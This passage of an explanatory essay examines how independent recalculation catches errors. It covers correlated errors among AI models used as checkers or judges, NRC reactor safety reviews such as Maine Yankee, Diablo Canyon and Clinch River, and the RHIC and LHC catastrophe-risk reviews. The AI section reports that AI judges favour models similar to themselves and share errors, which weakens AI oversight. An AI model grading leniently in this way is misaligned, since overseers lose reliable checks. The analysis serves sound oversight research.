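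Since every team studied the same plant, differences between their answers had to come from their methods and judgement. Comparing the answers is therefore a good way to find errors that the teams don't share, but it would not expose a mistake in the description of the plant, which would affect every team. The Joint Research Centre also hoped that the exercises would lead to consensus procedures. A common procedure makes teams agree more often, but if it has a fault, teams that would otherwise have made separate errors all make the same one.

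Comparing calculations with a real experiment can reveal both individual and shared errors. *SARNET benchmark on Phébus FPT3 integral experiment* (Davidovich, 2016) compares several teams' computer simulations of a damaged reactor core with measurements. People using the same code got significantly different results, which nuclear engineers call the user effect. The codes also failed to reproduce how iodine behaved in the containment building. Averaging results from more users could have reduced the user effect, but correcting the iodine predictions would have required better physical models.

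In the social science recalculations by Aczel and colleagues, too, analysts with the same data often got different effect sizes. This suggests that analysts' choices of method differ considerably, which helps catch errors. But it also means that a developer free to choose among five competent analysts can probably find one who agrees with it. Requiring an agreed method or choosing the analyst at random would prevent that, but analysts using an agreed method would again share its errors.

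### AI models as the second checker

A language model can recalculate a result in minutes, so second and third checks could take very little time. How useful they are depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would presumably exceed 33 percent too. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes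 become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Researchers often express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91 percent of the time.

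The questions in that test came from a collection chosen to study human disagreement, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar problem when newer models judged which of two responses was better. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time. Together, the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

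When flaws are rare, the correlation between two checkers' errors is close to b in the beta-factor model. If the figure of 0.56 carried over to risk calculations with a flaw rate of one in a thousand, two AI checkers would both be wrong about once in 1,800 times. The second check would cut the chance of an undetected flaw by less than half. The figure may not carry over, because judging responses is a different task from checking a calculation. Programming is a closer comparison. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that a vote among five programs achieved 44 percent of the gain that independence would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when the programs came from a single model.

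Forecasting is even more similar to estimating risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of that correlation may come from surprising events, which make all sensible forecasters wrong at once. Even so, asking a second model to estimate a catastrophic risk would probably add little.

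Mixing strong and weak models reduces shared error, but the added independence is worth little if the weak models judge badly. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

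Shared errors also make a model too lenient when it grades other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the grader's own. A model that helped write a risk estimate is therefore probably a poor choice to check it.

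These results count against relying on an AI checker's agreement, but much less against using one to look for mistakes. If a model reads all 200 transcripts in the hacking test and points to 14 saved passwords, a person can open the files and see whether it is right. A report that everything is in order gives the person nothing specific to check, but developers can measure how reliable such reports are. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the errors that models share, and a developer could do this by planting known mistakes in old calculations and counting how many each model misses.

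### What a machine-checked proof secures

Mathematical proofs can get a much stronger check from a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the stated definitions and assumptions. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, or whether the same AI model wrote and approved it. This nearly eliminates errors in the calculation, including those a second mathematician would share.

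The checker cannot test whether the assumptions are true. A machine-checked proof of the Castle Bravo designers' calculation would still have left out lithium-7. In the hacking test, a proof could show that the developer calculated the error range correctly from 12 successes in 200 tasks, but not that there were only 12 successes or that the tasks resembled real attacks.

A correct proof can also be about the wrong statement. For example, a developer might prove that a filter blocks every request on a formally defined list of dangerous requests, but an attacker can still send a dangerous request that the list doesn't cover. Someone who knows how attackers work has to judge whether the definition is adequate, and a second reviewer with the same training may miss the same omissions as the first.

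## How nuclear regulators decide when to recalculate a reactor safety analysis

A company that wants to build or run a reactor in the United States calculates what would happen in an accident and submits the results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC could recalculate most of the important results with its own software, but it recalculates only some of them.

### The 2,200-degree limit

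Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the fuel escapes. The chain reaction stops quickly, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If the cladding gets too hot, it reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and may shatter when cold water reaches it. US regulations therefore require the operator to show that no part of the cladding would exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius).

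Nobody can test this by breaking a pipe in a working plant, so engineers calculate it. For a short piece of cladding, the calculation is roughly

mc × dT/dt = Q − hA(T − T_c)

The piece's mass times its heat capacity times the rate at which its temperature T rises equals Q, the heat arriving from the fuel and from the reaction with steam, minus the heat the coolant carries away. That loss depends on the surface area A, the coolant temperature T_c, and h, a measure of how easily heat passes into the coolant. The hardest part is h, because it drops steeply when steam replaces water at the surface. An accident code divides the reactor into many small volumes, calculates how water and steam move between them, updates every temperature, and repeats this for each fraction of a second. The engineers then rerun the code for breaks of other sizes and in other places, because they have to find the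 worst one.

The NRC can run every step of the safety analysis with its own programs. According to the NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*, SCALE calculates the decay heat, PARCS the reactor's power, FAST the condition of the fuel, and TRACE the course of the accident. NRC staff take the pipe sizes, valve settings and other design details from the application, build a TRACE model, and compare the peak temperature it calculates with the company's. This independent recalculation could reveal a bug in the company's code but not a wrong pipe diameter in the application, because the NRC's model would use the same diameter.

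The companies' tools are also not fully independent of the NRC's. TRACE combines two older families of codes, TRAC and RELAP, which came out of NRC research. GE's reactor business uses TRACG, a version of TRAC, and several other companies built their methods partly on RELAP. If an equation inherited from the older codes is wrong, the company and the NRC may both be using it.

### When staff should recalculate

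In 2016 the NRC's office for new reactors gave its reviewers a short guide to these decisions, the NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016). It has four grounds for recalculating:

- The design has novel features, and the NRC has too little experience of approving anything similar.
- The company departs from an accepted method, and its justification raises fundamental concerns.
- Staff decide they need to confirm how a piece of equipment would respond to an accident.
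- Staff decide they need to confirm that the company has followed the NRC's guidance and regulations.

Only the first two are strictly triggers. The last two effectively leave the decision to staff, so most of the guidance is about how they should make it. The main factors work roughly as follows.

| Factor | More reason to recalculate | Less reason |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Result is close to the limit | Result is far from it |
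| Assumptions | Optimistic, or staff don't understand their basis | Conservative and well understood |
| Method | New to the NRC | Already approved |
| Design | Unlike earlier ones | Like one already approved |
| Equipment | Important to safety | Minor |

By default, reviewers at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should not recalculate a company's safety analysis. A reviewer who wants to do so should get a manager's approval and explain why the application isn't enough, or why recalculating would be more efficient. Even where the NRC's general review plan calls for a confirmatory analysis, staff should not do one every time just to be conservative. When they do one, they should check a sample of the company's cases.

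Staff should also use realistic assumptions, even though companies often use pessimistic ones, so the two results needn't match. If a company calculates a peak of 2,000 degrees with pessimistic assumptions, one would expect the NRC's realistic model to give a lower figure, such as 1,600. If the realistic model gave 2,050, the result would still be under the limit, but someone would have to find out why it was higher than the company's.

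Regulatory staff may not base a finding solely on their own calculation. If their result differs significantly from the company's, they must send the company a formal question, and the answer goes on the official record. The finding then rests on what the company has submitted. This keeps the company responsible for its own safety case and prevents staff from overlooking a discrepancy the way the navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter did.

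However, "confirmatory analysis" is a loose term that covers both running the company's design through an NRC code and reading the input and output files of the company's own code. The second is closer to a review.

### The operator's own check

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) general requirements for safety assessment, the operator must have its assessment independently verified before using it or sending it to the regulator. The verifiers must be qualified people who did not carry out the assessment, though they can work for the same company. They look over the whole assessment and examine in detail the parts that matter most for radiation risk. The regulator must then do a separate verification, which the operator may not count as its own.

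The second rule is more useful. Without it, a company could do a careless first check and the regulator a light second one, each relying on the other's work.

Operators also produce probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. When a US operator uses one to support a change to its licence, the NRC normally expects a peer review against an industry standard. The reviewers must not have worked on the assessment, but many come from other power companies or from consultancies that serve them. They examine enough of the model to agree on whether it is adequate, but don't build their own. Separate teams analysing the same plant have produced quite different answers, so a favourable peer review is weak evidence that another team would get the same number.

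The NRC keeps its own risk models of US plants, but they are not fully independent of the industry's. Dennis and Campbell explain in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that the NRC took most of its "success criteria" from the industry's models. These criteria specify what equipment has to work, and how quickly operators have to act, to prevent damage. Some plants that should have behaved alike had different criteria because the companies had used different methods, so the NRC recalculated some of the criteria for one common type of boiling-water reactor.

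### Maine Yankee

The Maine Yankee plant began operating with a licence for 2,440 megawatts of heat. By 1989 the NRC had raised the limit to 2,700, relying on an emergency-cooling analysis by the reactor's manufacturer. *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee* (Thompson, 1997) gave the NRC's commissioners a detailed account of what had gone wrong in the meantime.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, NRC staff worried that a small pipe break might be more dangerous than a large one. They asked every operator to justify its small-break method, and then to submit calculations for its own plant. Maine Yankee's engineering company, Yankee Atomic, proposed a version of RELAP called RELAP5YA. The NRC approved it six years later, with conditions on how the engineers could use it.

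The plant's own calculation was still missing in May 1989, when a Maine Yankee employee told the NRC's project manager by telephone that the RELAP5YA code was working and that the company would use it for the next refuelling. Three days later the project manager closed the matter by letter, without asking the technical staff. The company didn't use the code for that refuelling. It first applied RELAP5YA to the plant in 1993, in a way that broke the NRC's conditions, and never submitted the results for review.

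The NRC learned of this in December 1995 from anonymous allegations that Yankee Atomic had knowingly done inadequate analyses to support the power increases. It sent a team to the company's headquarters, and a month later it ordered the plant to stay at or below 2,440 megawatts, about 10 percent less than its licence allowed. The reactor was already shut down for repairs.

The NRC's inspector general found that staff had taken the unusual step of reviewing the code separately from its use at the plant, and had not followed up on the conditions. Staff didn't know that Maine Yankee was violating five of the conditions until the allegations arrived. One former project manager said he avoided taking notes of conversations with the company and destroyed any he did take. The inspector general wrote that "reliance on the licensee resounded throughout this investigation".

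An NRC task group then looked at how the agency had approved other emergency-cooling methods. It found sample applications, in which a company shows how it will use its codes in a full analysis, for all but two. The exceptions, RELAP5YA and a method from Siemens, both later turned out to have problems. Two cases don't prove much, but a sample application would have let the reviewers see how the engineers meant to use the code. The group also examined 22 power increases that had needed new safety reviews. Staff had not recorded in any of them that the company was using newly introduced codes within the conditions of their approval.

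The group recommended that the NRC require sample applications, inspect how companies use approved codes, and check the conditions whenever an application uses one. It also wanted a catalogue of approved codes, because staff had been relying on memory and hard-to-find documents. In its recommendations on reviewing codes, the group did not ask the NRC to do more calculations of its own.

That was a reasonable response to this failure, because recalculating what the company submitted could not have found a mistake in an analysis it never sent. But this episode shows a weakness in the later guidance, which treats an approved method as a reason not to recalculate. Approval is reassuring only if someone checks that the company is using the method the NRC approved.

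### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) built two reactors with largely mirror-image layouts at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. After geologists found a fault a few miles offshore, the company had to reanalyse the plant for a stronger earthquake. In September 1981 the NRC licensed Unit 1 for low-power tests. Within days, a PG&E engineer discovered that analysts had used a diagram of Unit 2 to calculate earthquake loads for part of Unit 1's containment building. As a result, the supports for some pipes and equipment had been designed for the wrong loads.

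Recalculating the loads would not have revealed this mistake. Someone had to compare the diagram with the plant.

In November 1981 the NRC suspended the licence and ordered an independent design verification programme. PG&E would pay for it, but the NRC had to approve the engineers, considering their independence as well as their competence. It soon emerged that PG&E had commented on drafts from the first consultant before the NRC saw them. Another firm, Teledyne Engineering Services, took over managing the programme. The verifiers checked samples of the design against the original documents, did their own calculations, and widened the samples when they found mistakes. There were many more mistakes, and PG&E went through much of the remaining design itself and modified large numbers of pipe supports.

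PG&E could not load fuel until November 1983 and received a full-power licence in November 1984, about three years after the engineer's discovery. The plant eventually cost about $5.5 billion, and California's ratepayer advocates argued that PG&E should bear $4.4 billion of it because of unreasonable management. That figure covers much more than the diagram error and the verification, so it is at best an upper bound on their cost. Much of the money also went on repairs that the plant needed regardless of the verification. A check before construction would have been far cheaper, because PG&E could have corrected the drawings instead of the building.

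At both plants, the first warning came from an individual rather than the regulator's routine checks. A rule about when to recalculate is therefore a poor substitute for giving engineers a way to report mistakes.

### Recalculation after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. If the Energy or Defense Department has tested a design, the NRC is not to revisit risks that the department has addressed. The NRC finished a reorganisation in June 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that wants the agency to work faster without losing technical capacity. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned that the changes must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight.

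One proposed NRC rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change much of the licensing process, but Power Magazine reports that safety findings would still have to meet the existing standard of "reasonable assurance". That standard has never required the NRC to recalculate any particular result, so keeping it doesn't settle how much recalculation the NRC will keep doing.

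The NRC staff's handling of a recent application is a better guide. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) wants to build a BWRX-300, a small reactor designed by GE Vernova Hitachi, at Clinch River in Tennessee. S&P Global reported that the NRC had planned to finish its safety evaluation by December 2026, about 17 months after accepting the application. Staff finished in June and recommended a construction permit, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026).

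Staff still did some calculations of their own. In an accident, the BWRX-300 relies on condensers that turn steam from the reactor back into water. If a small pipe break stays open, the condensers might lower the pressure in the reactor vessel below that of the surrounding containment. Gas could then flow back in through the break, collect in the condensers and make them less effective.

The NRC's *Safety Analyses*, the accident chapter of the staff's evaluation, describes how staff assessed the possibility of reverse flow from the containment into the reactor vessel. TVA's application had not examined a realistic worst case, so staff asked for one. GE provided a calculation for a steam break that modeled the vessel and containment separately and showed no reverse flow. Staff then used TRACE to model the first 72 hours after small steam and liquid breaks, with the vessel and containment modeled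 both separately and together. In the separate model, the vessel's pressure eventually fell low enough to allow reverse flow. In the more realistic combined model, it stayed above the containment's pressure. Staff concluded that the design was good enough for a construction permit, but TVA must show the same for the final design.

This is a good use of recalculation. The feature was new and important to safety, and the doubt was about a modelling choice, which re-running GE's calculation would not have tested. The recalculation also took relatively little work, because staff had already built the TRACE models while the NRC and the Canadian regulator, CNSC, were jointly reviewing GE's containment method. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether staff would now have time to build new models from scratch.

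In another case, staff resolved a question by reading closely rather than recalculating. They noticed that a redesigned cooling system seemed to keep containment pressure lower than the old one, although they expected it to transfer heat less well. GE's supporting documents showed that the new analysis had assumed a smaller break. Under comparable conditions, the new system was less efficient, as staff had expected.

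For radiation doses, the NRC says only that staff can do their own calculations "if deemed necessary". They would use a version of RADTRAD, the program TVA used, so their calculations would be closer to a re-run.

The calculation showing that the cladding stays below the 2,200-degree limit has had the least complete check. The NRC had approved GE's method for calculating containment pressure, but not one for showing that the fuel stays cool. Staff asked GE for preliminary results, which showed a large margin. In the worst small break GE analysed, the cladding never got hotter than at the start. Staff then proposed to exempt TVA from using an approved method at this stage. They reasoned that a construction permit doesn't allow TVA to load fuel, so an error can't cause an accident before the next review. GE plans to submit a method for approval in 2027.

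Staff also asked for extra calculations of one common fault and one accident, to see how far the results depended on operating conditions. The company defended its existing approach in reply. Staff accepted this for construction but not for an operating licence.

Postponing these checks is defensible, because a recalculation of an unfinished design may be out of date by the time the plant is ready. But postponing them repeats part of the risk at Diablo Canyon, because TVA will already have built much of the plant if the later analysis finds a serious problem. Staff tried to limit this risk by considering whether operating limits or small modifications could fix open issues.

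The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate group of experts, also reviewed the application, as the law requires. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), the committee supported the permit but pointed out that few reactors of this kind have ever run. It judged the analyses of water-flow stability reasonable but found little operating experience to compare them with, so it wants tests at the first plant to confirm them. Rerunning TRACE would not supply the missing evidence, which is about how real reactors behave.

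### What the applicant pays

The NRC bills applicants for its reviewers' time, including time spent on recalculation. In fiscal year 2025 the standard rate was $318 an hour. From October 2025, companies applying to build advanced reactors paid $148 an hour, because Congress had told the NRC to leave most overhead out of their bills. A 500-hour recalculation would cost the applicant $159,000 at the standard rate or $74,000 at the reduced rate.

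The company pays for the review but doesn't choose the reviewer, who doesn't depend on it for another contract. This removes one of the incentives that an evaluator can share with the developer that hired it. But the 2025 order weakens the arrangement by requiring the NRC to cap the hourly fees it can recover for each review. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency must fund further work from elsewhere, so a reviewer who wants another TRACE run may have to justify the cost as well as the safety need.

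## How physicists reviewed the risk of particle colliders

Several times, physicists have had to judge whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. Nobody could test this in advance, and no regulator had the job of redoing their calculations.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat would fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that this would not happen, because hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it. Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first test.

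*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), by Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, finds their argument convincing but points out that it gives no probability. The three mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they recommended further work. In 1959, however, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, had been ready to cancel the test if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a key figure in the original work, about this report. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

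The mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Los Alamos, later recalled that shortly before the test, a physicist asked him to check some arithmetic. When Hamming learned what it was for, he did the check himself instead of giving it to an assistant. He reported that the arithmetic seemed right, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for how readily the nuclei react, since nobody had done experiments at those energies. The physicist answered that he had asked for a check of the arithmetic, not the physics. The check could have caught an arithmetic error, but it didn't test the reaction rates, which were the doubtful part.

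### Strange matter, vacuum decay and black holes

A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to collide gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collides protons and lead nuclei at higher energies. Critics feared three kinds of accident.

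- **Strange matter.** Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks. If a small lump of it (a strangelet) were stable and negatively charged, it would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
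- **Black holes.** A collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallows matter instead of evaporating.

The main evidence against all three is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate how many. To match an LHC proton collision, a cosmic ray hitting a stationary proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Each second, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is

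5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two largest detectors combined. Cosmic rays have already caused more than 100,000 times as many comparable collisions on the Earth, and about a billion times as many on the Sun.

The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete because colliders can produce slower particles. Two beams that meet head-on can leave a new particle almost at rest, so it might stay inside the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and might fly through the Earth or break up on the way. This difference doesn't matter for a vacuum bubble, which would be deadly at any speed. For strangelets and black holes, physicists also have to show that some of those created by cosmic rays would have stopped somewhere and done visible damage.

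### The RHIC reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, commissioned a review from four physicists: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek. None was on the laboratory's staff, but Busza led one of the experiments planned for RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the final version of their review, rejects all three fears.

"Review of Speculative 'Disaster Scenarios' at RHIC" updates a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees on vacuum decay, which would spread outward as a bubble. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei have taken place in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us, and no bubble has. RHIC was planned to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of its starting a bubble should be below about 2 in 10³⁶.

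The strangelet scenario took more work to assess. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and be negatively charged, and a collision would have to produce such a lump. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely. Extrapolating from experiments at lower energies, they estimated that one dangerous strangelet would form in about 10⁴⁶ collisions.

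They also used the Moon as evidence, because it has iron-rich soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. If collisions between iron nuclei at lower energies are a fair comparison, the Moon's survival limits the risk over RHIC's lifetime to 2 in 100 billion. If only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. If one of the nuclei must also be as heavy as gold, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

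A second team, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, considered collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any strangelets those collisions left almost at rest would eventually be swept into new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovas. The team used the number of supernovas that astronomers see to calculate that the risk was at most 2 in 10⁸ over ten years.

Jaffe and colleagues redid parts of this calculation. They got the same collision rate, and their figures for how many strangelets would survive slowing down in lunar soil agreed to within a factor of two. This is the clearest case in the collider reviews of one team recalculating another's numbers. But the agreement didn't settle how strong the limit was, because Jaffe and colleagues also counted iron and lower energies, which gave about one in 10²¹. After corresponding with Kent and with Walter Wagner, a critic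 of the collider, they also acknowledged that the supernova limit would not apply if a strangelet lived long enough to do harm on Earth but decayed in space long before it reached a star.

The review also contains an arithmetic mistake that seems to have gone unnoticed. To show that RHIC can't make black holes, it calculates 2GM/Rc², a measure of gravity that reaches 1 when a black hole forms. It uses a mass M of 10⁴ GeV/c² and a radius R of 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres and gives 10⁻²², but those values give about 3 × 10⁻³³. The printed figure overstates the strength of gravity by a factor of more than 30 billion, so correcting it strengthens the argument.

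The theory behind the figure was a bigger problem, and redoing the arithmetic would not have revealed it. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why present-day accelerators couldn't make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances than the formula allows, and the LHC might produce black holes.

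### What Kent found

Kent accepted most of the physics but objected to how the physicists described their risk limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit, 2 in 10⁸ for a ten-year run, made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs, and 50 million times 2 in 10⁸ is 1, so the limit is consistent with the Earth probably being destroyed in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

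Kent later suggested how this second mistake might have happened. Under the assumptions behind that limit, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37 percent. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster, but almost no evidence against a one in 10,000 chance of one.

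The physicists had also never said how much risk would be acceptable. Kent multiplied their upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population, then six billion. This gave up to 120 expected deaths for the bound from Dar and colleagues, and up to 60,000 for the weakest bound in the revised Brookhaven paper. British rules for nuclear waste limited the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people to one in a million. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone gives a yearly limit of about one in 10¹⁵, and counting future generations could lower it to one in 10²².

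After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven authors removed their reassuring descriptions and said they would not judge what risk was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. He wanted limits on acceptable risk to be researched by experts with no stake in the experiment and agreed in advance. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), recommended having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws.

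Kent also made a mistake, doubling the weakest of the Brookhaven limits in his published article. He corrected it in 2015 after the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked about the figure.

### Survival as evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different kind of flaw in arguing from the Earth's survival that such disasters are rare. The Earth's survival is poor evidence because observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often planets are destroyed. The survival of other planets and stars is better evidence, because people could have lived to see them destroyed. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy observers before they could see it.

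For vacuum decay, they instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed earlier. From this they calculated, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Assuming that nature causes them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, they put the risk from colliders below one in 10¹² a year.

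In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent replied that this argument contained "a fundamental error". A danger that destroys only planets that already exist is no more likely to spare early planets than late ones, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about how likely that danger is. He added that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 might be only 10. The first objection is right about strangelets and black holes, but it doesn't make the older argument about vacuum decay valid, because a bubble would also destroy the region where a planet might later form. Even for vacuum decay, the correction makes little difference. It allows about a dozen expected bubbles since the Big Bang instead of about one, which raises the limit from 2 in 10³⁶ to roughly 2 in 10³⁵.

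Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed this flaw. They counted about 30 steps in the collider safety paper by Dar and colleagues. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 percent. That is the chance of a mistake, not of a disaster, but it is more than a million times the paper's yearly risk limit of 2 in 10⁹.

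### The LHC reviews

CERN's management requested its first LHC safety report before critics had focused on the machine. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) had six authors from six institutions, only one of whom worked at CERN. It found no basis for any conceivable threat. Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case* that the report's conclusion about black holes relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that they evaporate. No experiment has directly confirmed that prediction, and physicists had meanwhile proposed using colliders to test it, so critics reasonably asked why the Earth's safety should depend on it.

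CERN's management then commissioned the 2008 review by Ellis and colleagues. This time four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division. For black holes they relied on a much longer analysis by Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assume at each stage that the previous safeguard has failed.

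1. The LHC can make black holes only if extra dimensions make gravity unusually strong at short distances.
2. If it does make them, they should evaporate almost at once. Several derivations besides Hawking's support this. More generally, quantum theory implies that an object made from colliding quarks can decay back into ordinary particles.
3. If they don't evaporate, most would start with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both are still here.
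4. If they somehow lose their charge without evaporating, their growth depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth.
5. If the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

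The last two steps overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres, so a moderate error in either would not leave a gap between them. At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption less favourable to safety, taking the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. They also argued from neutron stars, which are even denser, but that argument depends on less certain facts about cosmic rays.

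Steps 2 and 3 are connected in a way that helps the argument, because black holes would lose their charge by a process much like the one that makes them evaporate. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, in which case the black holes would stay charged and stop in the Earth or the Sun. But steps 3 and 5 both use measurements of cosmic rays, so a serious error in those measurements could weaken both steps.

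The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. A panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the two 2008 papers. According to CERN Courier, the full committee of 20 then unanimously approved the panel's conclusion. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* goes through the arguments and endorses them but doesn't mention redoing any calculations, so this was a review rather than a replication. The panel also wasn't wholly detached, because one member, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had helped develop the model of particle production behind the strangelet argument.

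Physics World reported that Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, had sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never examined the physics.

### The physicists' reply

Jaffe and colleagues had a good answer to the demand for a limit that holds under the worst possible assumptions. No such limit exists, because a critic can always invent a strangelet with exactly the properties needed to escape every observation, and inventing one doesn't make it more likely to exist. They also stressed that their case rested on basic physics, with the cosmic-ray limits as extra support. Kent agreed that a limit is not an estimate and that the true risk may well be zero, so his figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit from one argument. He said that relying on theory might be defensible, but that Brookhaven had originally made a different case to the public.

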